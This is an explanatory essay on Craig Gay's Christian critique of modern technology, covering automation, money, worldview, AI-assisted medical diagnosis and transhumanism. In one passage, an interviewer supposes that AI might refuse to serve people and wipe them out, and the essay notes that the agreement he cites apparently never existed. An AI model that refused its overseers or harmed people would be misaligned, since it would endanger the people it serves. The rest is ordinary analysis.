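# Craig M. Gay's "Modern Technology and the Human Future" (2018)

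## What does the book argue about modern technology?

*Modern Technology and the Human Future: A Christian Appraisal* (2018) is a work of Christian social criticism by Craig M. Gay, professor of interdisciplinary studies at Regent College, a graduate school of theology in Vancouver. Gay argues that modern machinery, especially automated machinery, tends to diminish ordinary embodied human life. He blames the money economy and a habit of seeing the world as raw material. His answer comes from Christian doctrine, chiefly the incarnation, the teaching that God became a human being with a body in Jesus Christ.

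In Regent College's *Craig Gay on Technology* (2018), an interview before the book's launch, Gay says that growing up in Silicon Valley in the 1960s and 1970s gave him an insider's view of the digital revolution. He also worked for his father's technology start-up, according to Bass's *A Review of Modern Technology and the Human Future*. He earned his doctorate at Boston University under the sociologist Peter Berger. His Regent College faculty page, *Craig M. Gay*, lists three earlier books that lead up to this one: *With Liberty and Justice for Whom?* (1991), on the dispute among evangelical Christians over capitalism; *The Way of the (Modern) World* (1998), on why modern people are tempted to live as if God did not exist; and *Cash Values* (2004), on money and worth.

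The book has five chapters, a personal conclusion and an epilogue. Bradley (2019), in *Modern Technology and the Human Future*, a review that takes the book's own title, as several of them do, follows the argument through in this order:

- Chapter 1, "Machine Technology and Human Being": the case that automatic machines are harming thought, work and relationships.
- Chapter 2, "The Momentum and Inertia of Modern Technological Development": the economic forces behind the machines.
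- Chapter 3, "The Technological Worldview": the ideas behind them.
- Chapter 4, "Remembering Where We Are and Who We Are": the Christian story from creation to the end of history, with the stress on bodies.
- Chapter 5, "What On Earth Shall We Do?": what Christians can reasonably do about it.
- "A Personal Conclusion": Gay's own life with technology, including his pleasure in high-performance bicycles.
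- "Epilogue: On Eucharistic Embodiment": the Eucharist, the Christian rite of bread and wine, as the practice that ties the threads together.

### Tools, machines and bodies

Gay defines technology broadly. In a radio interview, Family Policy Matters' *Technology vs. Humanity* (2020), he described it as the development of practical tools and processes to improve the quality of our lives. Houses, clothes, cooked food and even speech count as technology, because each gives people some distance from what he called the tyranny of natural existence. Modern technology is the "systematic application of scientific knowledge to practical tasks". He said he was deeply grateful for it.

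Gay's specific target is what he calls automatic machine technology, a category that rests on a distinction between tools and machines. Gill, in *Modern Technology and the Human Future*, explains that a person uses a tool for a particular purpose, whereas a machine follows its programming and replaces human choice and action as far as possible. Bass traces the distinction to the Catholic theologian Romano Guardini. Gay's road bike is an example of a tool. He described it to Regent College as a gallery of sophisticated technologies, but it moves only when someone pedals. The distinction is one of degree, because machines replace human choice and action only "as far as possible", and plenty of equipment falls somewhere in between.

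Throughout the book, Gay judges technology against what he calls "ordinary embodied human being", by which he means the activity of living in a body, in a particular place, among other people and things. He told the film teacher John Bucher that technology ought to enhance people's embodied engagement with one another and with the created world (Bucher and Gay, 2019, *Technology and the Human Future*). He takes the incarnation as God's endorsement of that kind of life, which is also why he rejects transhumanism, the movement to carry human beings past their biological limits. Readers who do not share the doctrine will want some other reason to accept his standard. Gay seems to know this, since he writes chapter 1 for "even the skeptical reader" and argues there largely from experience.

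That chapter's thesis, which Gill places on page 19, is that automatic machine technology, given where it is heading, is "more likely to detract from our ordinary embodied experience" than to enhance it. Because this is a claim about a likely tendency, one excellent machine would not refute it, but Gay does have to show that the tendency exists and explain where it comes from.

Gay does not reject technology. He writes that our technologies often help us to become more ourselves, closer to each other, more engaged with the world and better able to worship God, and he wants people to judge new devices by the same criteria. His example of a technology that meets them dates from about 3,500 years ago.

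### The alphabet

Gay's argument about the alphabet begins with the Christian belief that the purpose of human life is to love God and neighbour. Such self-giving love requires a mature person who can act freely and take responsibility for the act, and Gay doubts that human nature alone produces such people. He follows the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who held that the earliest peoples felt themselves part of a single stream of being, with no clear boundaries between animals, plants, kings and gods. A responsible person has to be able to stand outside that stream. Voegelin found this break, which he called a "leap in being", in ancient Israel, where a God wholly outside nature spoke to Abraham and Moses by name and expected a reply. As evidence he pointed to the Old Testament's portraits of individual character. Babylonian, Assyrian and Egyptian rulers left no comparable portraits,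 and their personalities are hidden behind their office.

Gay connects revelation to technology by observing that Israel recorded its covenant with God in written texts. The cultural historian Walter Ong held that writing separates the knower from the known, and so opens up an inner life that a person can examine. Gay says the phonetic alphabet did this for more people than any other script could, because it is easy to learn. Northern Semitic peoples invented it around 1500 BC, apparently to keep track of simple commercial transactions. Its letters stand for spoken sounds and no longer for visible things, which loosened the tie between human culture and the natural world.

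That last point comes from the philosopher David Abram, who regrets the loosening and blames it for the ecological crisis. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan similarly traced Western technical control over nature to the alphabet. Gay finds Abram's charge against Christian civilisation debatable and thinks McLuhan got carried away by his own rhetoric, but he agrees with both that the alphabet changed the people who used it. He calls the result "response-ability", the capacity to answer God and neighbour as a person.

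The historical evidence gives this argument only limited support. Gay quotes Berger as saying that Israel repudiated the older culture of Syria-Palestine along with those of Egypt and Mesopotamia. If Northern Semitic peoples invented the alphabet, then some of Israel's neighbours had it too and did not make the same leap, so the alphabet at most helped. A well-known psychological study also counts against strong claims of this sort. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a script of their own outside school, which made it possible to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. Vai literacy brought specific skills closely tied to how people used the script, but no general change in how they reasoned. The study tested individuals, not a civilisation over a thousand years, so it does not refute Ong outright,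 but it does make his larger claims harder to accept as stated.

Gay needs only the modest claim that traders devised a writing system to keep their accounts, and that it ended up preserving the scriptures on which later generations based their idea of themselves. The inventors could not have foreseen this. If one technology can enlarge human life without anyone intending it, another can presumably diminish it in the same way, even if its engineers mean well.

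### Money, momentum and inertia

In Chapter 2, Gay uses two terms from physics, momentum and inertia, to explain why modern machinery tends to diminish human life. Momentum, as Jackson Watts explains in the Helwys Society Forum's *Modern Technology and the Human Future*, is the force that technological development has gathered, mostly over the last 150 years. Inertia is the direction of that development, towards "automatism", a word Gay takes from the historian of technology Lewis Mumford for machinery that works without people. Together they make embodied human beings less and less necessary, and Gay thinks overcoming them will take a concerted effort (p. 60).

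Bass reports that Gay treats money as an old technology that came into its own in the seventeenth century and, like the machine, distracts people from material things and their real value. Capitalism adds investors, who always welcome a larger return. Eddy Wu, reviewing the book for Reading Religion, quotes Gay's inference on page 82 that technological development often seems to have "no final purpose beyond that of simply delivering 'more'". Gay also uses the market to explain the dizzying pace of change and the restlessness of modern culture.

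In the Regent College interview, Gay explained how the pursuit of profit leads to automation. People are hard to predict, hard to control and expensive, while machines are fast, relatively cheap and getting better at all sorts of things. A firm that compares the two will replace people where it can, and its competitors will have to follow. No one involved has to want human life to be diminished for this to happen. Customers also contribute. Bob on Books' *Modern Technology and the Human Future* gives the example of shoppers who prefer big-box stores and online sellers because the goods cost less, and who lose the local main street and their acquaintance with its shopkeepers.

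This part of the argument seems strong, and it needs no theology. But cost only explains why firms automate. It doesn't explain why the people who use the machines or work beside them should be worse off, since a machine can also take over work that nobody misses. For that, Gay relies on the evidence of harm in chapter 1.

Gay also writes that believers under the Protestant ethic were "all but mandated" to improve the material conditions of life by inventing devices, raising output, cutting costs, speeding up transport and opening new markets (p. 71).

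The idea comes from the sociologist Max Weber, and economists have tested it. Weber held that the Reformation gave money-making a moral footing by turning everyday work into a "calling", a task that God sets. Cantoni (2013), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, compared 272 cities in the German lands between 1300 and 1900 and found that Protestant and Catholic cities grew at similar rates. From 1555 each prince could impose his denomination on his subjects, so a city's religion had little to do with its people's taste for business. Becker and Woessmann (2009), in *Was Weber Wrong?*, did find a Protestant lead in the 452 counties of late nineteenth-century Prussia, where mostly Protestant counties paid 9.1 per cent more income tax per head than mostly Catholic ones. But literacy could account for practically the whole lead, and Protestants were more literate because Luther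 had wanted every Christian to read the Bible. Edwards (2016) reworked the Prussian data and rejected the literacy explanation too. None of these economists measured a sense of duty to invent things, and Cantoni's Protestants were mostly Lutherans, while Weber wrote chiefly about Calvinists (though Cantoni found no advantage in the Calvinist territories either). Still, a mandate as strong as the one Gay describes ought to have had some effect on the growth of Protestant cities. The damage to his case is limited, because a firm today will compare the price of a machine with a wage whatever its founder's ancestors believed. And if Becker and Woessmann are right, Protestantism helped the economy by spreading reading, a technology Gay praises in chapter 1.

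### The mechanical world picture

Gay follows Mumford in holding that a change in thinking came before the machines (p. 99, reported by Watts). People first had to learn to see nature as a mechanism of inert material that they could use as they liked, a view Gay calls, after Mumford, the "mechanical world picture". Its everyday form is what Gay calls the technological worldview, the habit of treating life as a set of problems for technique to solve. Gill quotes Berger's version from page 10, that modern societies assume "all human problems can be converted into technical problems", and that if the technique does not yet exist, somebody will have to invent it.

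Chapter 3 traces the history of this picture. Gay covered much the same history in a public lecture, *Tech Not Neutral #1* (Gay, 2019), working backwards from Descartes. The history is easier to follow in chronological order.

The story starts with theologians of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and the movement that contemporaries called the *via moderna*, the modern way. Its best-known doctrine is nominalism, which holds that general kinds such as "tree" or "human being" are names we give to individual things, not realities in their own right. Earlier thinkers had seen nature as an order in which God gave everything a place and purpose, and had thought the human task was to fit in. If kinds are only names, it is harder to find such purposes in the things themselves. Gay quotes the historian Brad Gregory, who concludes that nature became raw material for human desires. Gay himself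 claims only that these developments "may well lie behind" modern technological culture.

Protestants then made mastery a duty. Gay draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argues in *Sources of the Self* that Calvinists in particular gave the practical use of nature a spiritual meaning. Believers served God by working in the world, and they kept themselves from loving worldly things in God's place by treating them strictly as instruments. The Puritan preacher Richard Sibbes told his listeners to use the world as a servant and keep it under their feet. Gay also draws on the Canadian philosopher George Grant, who argues that the religious reason faded but the drive survived, and that people now pursue technological mastery with much the same fervour in the name of human liberation.

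Descartes supplied the physics for this picture in the seventeenth century. He held that all of nature consists of the same basic stuff, bits of matter that take up space and collide, and that colours, sounds and tastes are by-products of the collisions. Because people can describe the collisions mathematically, they can predict and perhaps control them, and so become, in Descartes's phrase, the masters and possessors of nature. Gay grants that the method has worked extremely well, but he objects that its success has made other ways of seeing hard to imagine and that people end up applying it to themselves.

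Gay draws on Martin Heidegger's essay *The Question Concerning Technology*. A windmill turns only when the wind blows, whereas modern technology unlocks energy hidden in nature and stores it for use on demand. Heidegger used the word "enframing" for the outlook that makes this technology possible, in which people see things as "standing reserve", stock with no integrity of its own apart from its use. Farmers filled granaries long before anyone built a power station, but under enframing the stored thing counts only as a supply. People come to be seen the same way, as the expression "human resources" suggests. Heidegger thought that science shares this outlook, because scientists insist on getting from nature only what is regular, repeatable and measurable.

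Taylor calls this posture the "instrumental stance" and stresses that modern people also take it toward themselves, working on their own desires and habits until these meet the desired specification. Gay calls the stance "overdetermined" (p. 129, quoted by Bob on Books), meaning that it grew from several sources and that both science and modern moral conviction now support it.

The sources do not all fit together, however. In the lecture, Gay connects the mechanical picture with a late medieval break from a theology that had drawn on Plato and Aristotle. He then follows Heidegger, who thought the trouble began with Plato and Aristotle. "Overdetermined" describes several causes pushing the same way, but these two accounts disagree about whether Greek philosophy is the problem or the cure. Gay's description of the modern attitude is the better part of the chapter, and one can accept it without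 settling where the attitude came from. Its origins matter more when he comes to the remedy, because two of the causes he blames, late medieval theology and Calvinism, are themselves Christian.

### Why technology is not neutral

"Technology is not neutral" is the first sentence of the publisher's description, and Gay's lecture carries nearly the same title. The reasoning, put together from the interviews and the lecture, goes roughly like this:

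1. What people do with technology depends on who they think they are and what kind of world they think they live in.
2. Modern people mostly think of the world as stuff for them to use, and of the body's limits as problems to overcome.
3. The market rewards machines that need fewer people.
4. Outlook and market therefore set a course, towards automation and away from embodied life, before any particular device reaches a buyer.
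5. Life among the devices then confirms people in the outlook, because people learn who they are from their relations with what surrounds them, and those relations have become relations with stock.

If this is right, the familiar reply that everything depends on how we use a device is true but does not go far enough. Gay says so in the Regent College interview, where he also denies that even modern technology, as such, is the real problem. A careful user can make good use of a phone without changing the general course of technology. Bass is fiercer, writing that modern technology is "intrinsically nihilistic" and has no aim except its own spread. Gay is milder in the interview. He does see nihilism, the belief that all values are human constructions, in modern culture, but he traces it to the culture's picture of the world and not to its technology.

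It is less clear how the two causes fit together, and the reviewers disagree about it. According to Watts, Gay thinks people don't resist technological development mainly because it is closely tied to economic interests (p. 57). According to Bradley, Gay thinks people are so unconcerned because Western culture has thoroughly absorbed the mechanistic worldview. In the lecture, Gay grants that many of the reasons for the drift away from embodied life are economic, but calls the distorted view of the world the more pressing problem. Which cause comes first matters in practice because Gay concludes that "we need a change of mind" (p. 130), which might do a great deal against a bad picture of the world but would do much less against a competitor with lower labour costs.

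## What does Gay say about automation, AI and transhumanism?

According to Eddy Wu in Reading Religion, Gay describes three harms of automation in his first chapter (pp. 35–54): machines are "reprogramming" the mind to favor speed and efficiency over slow, deliberate thinking, threatening to cause mass unemployment, and encroaching on private life.

### Thought, work and private life

Watts notes that Gay's discussion of thinking relies partly on the journalist Nicholas Carr, who argued in *The Shallows* (2010) that the constant flow of online information leaves people more distracted and less able to think rigorously. This would trouble Gay even if nobody became less productive, because the inner life he credits to reading and writing takes long, quiet attention. In his 2019 interview with Bucher, Gay quoted Kierkegaard on noise. Kierkegaard wrote that if he were a doctor he would prescribe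 silence, because nobody could hear the Word of God any more. He was complaining about nineteenth-century publishers, though, so at least some of the noise predates the machines Gay has in mind.

Gay argues that firms automate to save money, and the fear of mass unemployment follows from this. As a former college administrator, he knows the pressure from his own work, since an online degree lets a college hire fewer teachers and do without much of a campus. He does not expect the people who keep their jobs to gain much leisure. When Bucher brought up the old promise that machines would shorten the working week, Gay replied that in a civilisation where time is money, people fill whatever time they save, and that new technology will probably make this worse.

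By 2025 the evidence pointed to lower employment among young workers in some occupations, rather than mass unemployment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady.

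Watts writes of personal relationships rather than private life, which is Wu's term. Gay told Bucher, citing the psychologist Sherry Turkle, that people learn the art of conversation by practising it, and that time spent looking at screens takes away from time spent looking into each other's eyes. He expects loneliness to follow. The reviewer at Bob on Books says much of the chapter is about deskilling, in which people lose a manual or mental skill because a machine now does the work. Conversation and concentration fit this description too, since people maintain both through practice.

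### Masters and slaves

Gay writes that the master/slave relation is "nearly as dehumanizing for the master" as it is for the slave (p. 31, quoted by Bass). He is answering the many people who take comfort in thinking that they are in control and the machine is their servant. Bass connects the passage with the word "robot", which comes from a word for forced labour and which the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*

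The best-known version of the idea is Hegel's, in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Hegel's master lives off the slave's work and comes to depend on it, while the slave learns from shaping things and grows more capable. The master also wants respect, but can get it only from someone he refuses to treat as an equal. *False Frankensteins*, an essay on mastery over computers, gives another version, about character. It concedes that computers feel no pain and have no will, so objections based on a slave's rights don't apply to them, but argues that owning slaves debases the owner.

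Little of this applies to ordinary machines. Slave-owners become cruel because they have someone to be cruel to, whereas running a dishwasher involves no cruelty to anyone. "Nearly as dehumanizing" is hard to accept even of real slavery, where one party owned the other. Hegel's point about dependence does apply to machines, because a master who never does the work forgets how to do it. Andy Crouch, reviewing the book for Christianity Today, gives the example of a soldier in a powered suit, whose muscles may waste away once they only send signals to the machine. This claim is about particular abilities, and it may be true of only some machines.

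### Diagnosis by machine

Medicine is a hard case for Gay because machines may save lives there. When Regent College asked him whether a net reduction in human suffering isn't a good thing, he answered with Crouch's line that technology can save lives but does little "to form human beings in the things that make them worth serving and saving". He told Bucher he was sure that the new systems for medical diagnosis were very good, but it seemed tragic to him to weaken ordinary physicians' ability to diagnose disease and to leave patients dependent on machinery.

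Gay concedes that the machines work, so evidence that they do does not refute him, but it shows what patients would give up if hospitals did without them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

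In a trial by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI caught 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 per cent. Gommers and colleagues did not measure deaths from breast cancer or report how well the radiologists could read a scan alone after working with AI. The trial therefore gives fairly clear evidence that patients benefit, but does not establish how AI affects doctors' skill.

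A Polish study of colonoscopy bears directly on skill. In late 2021, four centres began using AI to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. One possible reason is that doctors look around less when AI points out growths for them. In a separate experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on.

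However, this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed somewhat, and that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 31.9 per cent of examinations at first and in 39.5 per cent with AI. After its removal the rate was 36.3 per cent, which was no real change from the start once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients. The experienced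 doctors' rate stayed at 27 or 28 per cent throughout. Pedersen and colleagues think that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may wear off.

That is only mildly reassuring, because hospitals that adopt AI do not usually plan to remove it. The Polish arrangement is closer to the future Gay describes, and it also suggests that doing some examinations without AI is not enough to maintain the skill.

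Unaided skill matters most when the machine is wrong, and Sánchez reviews some worrying experiments on this. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. In another, ten British readers looked at cancers that an AI had missed. They found 71 per cent working alone and 39 per cent with the AI's prompts. Both experiments included far more machine errors than a clinic would see, so they show that doctors rely on the machine, but not how often patients are harmed.

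Gay therefore seems to be right about dependence, and he may be right about skill. The word "tragic" is harder to defend. A woman whose cancer is found early has gained more than her radiologist has lost, and hospitals could follow Sánchez's suggestion and audit how well their doctors perform unaided. Gay's case could also weaken further. In a small trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors working through written cases scored 76 per cent with GPT-4, by now an old model, and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. If results like that hold up with real patients, people who insist on a skilled human will sometimes get a worse diagnosis.

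### Caution about AI

In the same interview, Bucher told Gay that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and other technology leaders had signed an agreement to stop if AI reached a certain level, because they feared it would refuse to serve and might wipe people out. There seems to have been no such agreement. Musk did sign the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which included strict safety measures for self-improving systems but no level at which to stop. Gates said in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence, but that was not a commitment to stop. Gay did not challenge Bucher's claim, but his answer does not depend on it.

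Gay said it is "probably not a good idea to push AI out too far" because nobody can foresee what will come of it. He called such caution "consonant with Christian insight" and argued for it from Genesis, where God curses the ground after Adam and Eve disobey. Gay took the ground to mean human work in general. He concluded that everything people do, including good things, will have unintended consequences, and that larger actions will have larger ones.

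This worry differs from the one Bucher raised, because Gay's argument would apply even to a machine that had no desires and never turned against people. Bass likewise finds Gay untroubled by a possible robot apocalypse and much more concerned that the mechanical world picture is wearing away people's freedom.

The curse in Genesis mentions thorns, thistles and sweat, but the rule about larger actions is Gay's own addition. A reader can accept it without accepting Genesis, since sociologists have studied unintended consequences at least since Robert Merton's 1936 essay. The rule is a rather blunt guide to AI, though. It counts equally against a worldwide vaccination campaign, and it doesn't specify how far is too far. The alphabet also had enormous unintended consequences, and Gay is glad of them. Whether people can undo a mistake probably matters more than the size of the action, and would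 be a better basis for caution with AI.

Gay does not appear to have published anything since 2022 on generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

### The argument from the risen body

Gay is much firmer about transhumanism, because here he thinks Christian doctrine settles the matter. His target is the idea that the next stage of human evolution may be to move out of bodies and into machinery. The argument he gave Bucher goes roughly like this:

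1. Christ rose from the dead in a human body.
2. Christ is still a human being in a human body, and will return in one.
3. The risen Christ shows what God wants human beings to become, and they too will rise in bodies.
4. So leaving the body cannot be the human destiny.

A non-Christian can reject the first premise, and then has no reason to accept the second. Someone who admires Jesus as a moral teacher can reject the third, because a good teacher need not be a model for humanity's future.

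Such readers can still find partial support for Gay's conclusion on other grounds. Lorrimar (2019), in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, draws on research suggesting that the body shapes thought. People speak of a warm welcome because physical affection warms them, and of "more" as "up" because the level rises when they fill a glass. *The Disappearing Human* (2017) goes further, arguing that a computer could not reproduce human consciousness without a significant loss, because chemical signals that affect mood travel between the brain, the gut and the immune system. These are reasons to expect that a mind copied into a computer would be different and perhaps poorer. They don't rule out copying the rest of the body too, and a dying person might accept the loss.

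Some advocates of uploading agree that bodies matter, though the roboticist Hans Moravec, who popularised uploading in 1988, wrote that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the rest is "mere jelly". Lorrimar points out that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects an uploaded mind to need some kind of body, since so much human thinking concerns physical needs and desires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed simulated bodies that would provide the same sensations as real ones. Gay would presumably reject these too, because he values engagement with other people and with the created world, and a simulation is not the created world. An uploader could answer that the other people, at least, would be real.

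Gay's argument also does not address most of transhumanism. Crouch, following the theologian Jacob Shatzer, warns against reducing the movement to ageing technologists who want to upload their brains. Many transhumanists want to reshape the body or add to its powers. Someone who hopes to live to 150 in good health could accept all four of Gay's statements.

### Gnosticism and the Christian transhumanists

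According to Bass, Gay classes the technological worldview as a kind of gnosticism, after the ancient religious movements that offered secret knowledge as a way out of the body. *The Disappearing Human* describes the gnostics as believing that something divine was trapped in the human body, that the earth was a larger prison around it, and that true freedom meant returning to a realm of light. Some transhumanists hope for a similar escape. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge has speculated that people may come to regard their biological lives as "extended childhoods" before real life begins in cyberspace. Transhumanists do not usually believe in a divine spirit, however, and what Moravec describes is only a pattern that needs a computer to run on.

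The comparison with gnosticism is also a serious charge for Christians, because the early church condemned the gnostics partly for their contempt for the material world that God had made. The comparison fits mind uploading fairly well. It fits the wider technological worldview less well, since people who see the world as raw material generally want more of it, while the gnostics wanted to escape it.

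Some Christians share Gay's belief in the resurrection but welcome transhumanism. The Christian Transhumanist Association states in its published affirmation that God is renewing creation, including humanity, and that Christ calls people to take part by working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death. It regards science and technology as a natural outgrowth of being made in God's image.

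*The Disappearing Human* reports the views of Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion. Biblical writers describe the resurrected body as very different from the old one, so Mercer thinks a person might also live on in a cyborg or hybrid body. In his view, Christians should embrace such a creature if God and human beings created it together and the people involved used ethical means.

Both sides can cite the New Testament. Paul writes that the dead will rise with a "spiritual body" and that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, but in Luke's Gospel the risen Jesus has flesh and bones and eats fish. Crouch, who sides with Gay, grants that the resurrection involves "something like an upgraded human body", though one that still bears its wounds. Gay's argument is therefore stronger against having no body than against having a very different one. To answer Mercer, or the person who hopes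 to reach 150, he has to add that the new body is God's to give and that people should not try to build it themselves. He seems to believe this, since Bob on Books reports his view that people often use technology to evade the body's weakness and the reality of death, and that the hope of resurrection delivers Christians from trying to save or extend their lives that way.

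## What Christian alternative does Gay propose?

Gay offers Christians an old way of seeing the world, but very few rules for using their phones. Bass reports that Gay will not call technology a "problem" to "fix", because anyone looking for a fix is already treating life as an engineering job. In Gay's view, God will put right whatever is sinful in technology, and in the meantime people need a "change of mind" (p. 130).

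In his 2019 lecture, Gay described this as a change in how people attend to things. He warned against nostalgia, since there is no lost innocence to go back to. Modern people, he said, lack the chance to meet something outside themselves that might discipline what they make and want. He relied on the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, whose *I and Thou* (1923) describes two ways of relating to the world. In an I–It relation, a person deals with an object and only the person speaks, while in an I–Thou relation the other party can answer. Buber warned readers not to reserve I–Thou for God and I–It for everything else, because anyone who knows the world as something to use will come to know God in the same way.

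Gay thinks the change will come through "remembering what the Christian religion says" about where and who we are (p. 135, quoted in Wu). In the Christian Post interview *Technology challenges to the Church*, he said that Catholics had lost touch with their own teaching as much as Protestants had, though he saw some hope in the return of catechism, the systematic teaching of basic doctrine.

Remembering the incarnation can't be enough. Gay blames Christians for part of the trouble, and the Puritans who wanted to master the world had not forgotten the incarnation. They knew their doctrine far better than most churchgoers do now. Much therefore depends on which parts of the tradition Gay brings back.

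### Creation, fall, redemption, consummation

In Chapter 4, Gay reads the Bible as one story in four parts. The first is creation, the belief that a good God made the world on purpose. According to a reader on Goodreads, Gay takes this to mean that the variety of created things is something to nurture, not an obstacle to get past (p. 138). He told The Christian Post that God delights in seeing creatures thrive, and that the human task is to help them do it. A maker should therefore ask what a thing is good for in its own right. But the task of helping creatures thrive can't extend to all of them, since that would include the smallpox virus.

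Gay describes the human task as "primarily one of stewardship" (p. 169, quoted in a reader's blog review from May 2019). In the lecture, however, he complained that modern people think they may use or steward nature "as we see fit". The two remarks are consistent if he is objecting to "as we see fit". A steward looks after property for an owner, and Gay's main rule of Christian discipleship is that "we are not our own".

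The fall is Adam and Eve's disobedience and the damage that followed. Gay's reading of the curse on the ground, which he also used to argue for caution about AI, implies that even good work will go wrong. He adds that people turn to technology to escape the weakness of their bodies. So an inventor should expect side effects and be a little suspicious of the motive for inventing.

Redemption turns on the incarnation, which in Gay's view confers "staggering value upon ordinary fleshly existence" (p. 133). From page 153 Jackson Watts quotes his strongest claim about the body, that it is the "very means by which and in which our spirits are enabled" to love God and neighbour and to do necessary work. Suppose someone cooks for a sick neighbour, carries the food over and stays while the neighbour eats. That person loves the neighbour with arms, legs and an afternoon. If an app sends the same meal,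 the neighbour eats just as well, but the sender has done much less of the loving. (The sender may of course spend the afternoon on somebody who needed it more.)

Consummation is the end of the story, when Christians expect God to raise the dead and renew the world. Gay told Regent College that human beings will remain "fully and magnificently enfleshed" in a creation that Christ has prepared as their home. If the material world has such a future, nobody should treat it as disposable. Bob on Books says Gay wants an approach to technology that "practices resurrection", a phrase that the poet Wendell Berry made famous. Gay said on Family Policy Matters that one way Christians can do this is to meet in a real place at a real time, as a foretaste of what they are waiting for.

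### Irenaeus and Luther

As Watts points out, Gay relies heavily on Irenaeus, the second-century bishop of Lyons, for his account of creation, fall and redemption. Irenaeus suits Gay's argument because he wrote *Against Heresies* largely to refute the gnostics, and he insisted that God created the flesh and will save it. He also lived a thousand years before the theologians whom Gay blames for emptying nature of purpose.

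Irenaeus thought that God made Adam and Eve something like children, meant to grow up. Springer (2019), in *Irenaeus of Lyons on the Spiritual Life*, approaches Irenaeus's whole account of the spiritual life through Genesis 1:26–27, where God makes human beings in the divine image and likeness. The idea of growth suits Gay's first chapter, in which self-giving love requires a maturity that people acquired over time, with some help from writing. But it is also risky for Gay, because if human beings are unfinished, a transhumanist can offer to finish them. Irenaeus replied that people are God's workmanship and should wait for the hand of their maker, an answer that will satisfy only those who believe in the maker.

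Gay's other main authority here, Martin Luther, is harder to fit into his history, because Luther studied at Erfurt under teachers of the *via moderna*, the school Gay blames. In the Heidelberg Disputation of 1518, Luther argued that people come to know God through suffering and the cross rather than by reasoning from the splendour of the world. Gay infers that loving a neighbour often means relieving suffering, but that suffering is also where "the living God often chooses to meet us" (p. 165). Watts takes this to mean that relieving suffering requires discernment, because people can make an idol of the technology they use to do it.

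A patient may look back on an illness and feel that God was there, but that gives a doctor no reason to withhold morphine. Nor can anyone use the principle to decide which suffering to leave alone. It seems safest to apply it only to one's own suffering.

### Repentance and the household inventory

In Chapter 5, Gay first asks Christians to repent of seeing nature as raw material and of the pursuit of autonomy, which Watts says rests on the lie that human beings get to define who they are. Gay then asks them to "refuse to abet the disintegrating tendencies" of their society and try to keep the world "endurable so that the gospel stands some chance of being heard" (p. 170).

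Gay's most usable principle is that "personal ends simply cannot be achieved through exclusively impersonal means" (p. 188). Personal ends include friendship, marriage and bringing up children, while impersonal means include productivity targets and cost-benefit analysis. The principle is close to true by definition, since friendship requires people to take part in it, and the word "exclusively" makes it milder than it sounds. A man can let his calendar remind him of his sister's birthday without harm if he then rings her. If software also writes and sends the greeting, he has taken no part in it. Most real cases fall between these two, and the principle is not much help with them.

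Gay's practical steps are modest. Bradley reports that he tells families to take inventory of where devices are in their homes and what part they play, and then to limit them. He wants churches, schools and other associations that exist mainly to form people to be equally watchful. The May 2019 blog review quotes a passage from page 177 in which technology is in its place when it "starts great conversation" and out of place when it stops people from talking and listening to each other. In his interview with Bucher, Gay also recommended Andy Crouch's practice of technology fasting, because people don't realise how addicted they are until they have to go without. He does not use social media, partly on principle and partly, he told Family Policy Matters, because he is too old for it.

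### The Eucharist and the device paradigm

The epilogue is about the Eucharist, and Bass says Gay follows the philosopher Albert Borgmann, whose main book, *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, came out in 1984. *Liturgy in a Technological Society* (2014) notes Borgmann's heavy debt to Heidegger. Borgmann, however, saw a pattern in everyday life, the "device paradigm", that people go along with but could resist, and he did not regard technology as a force beyond all human control.

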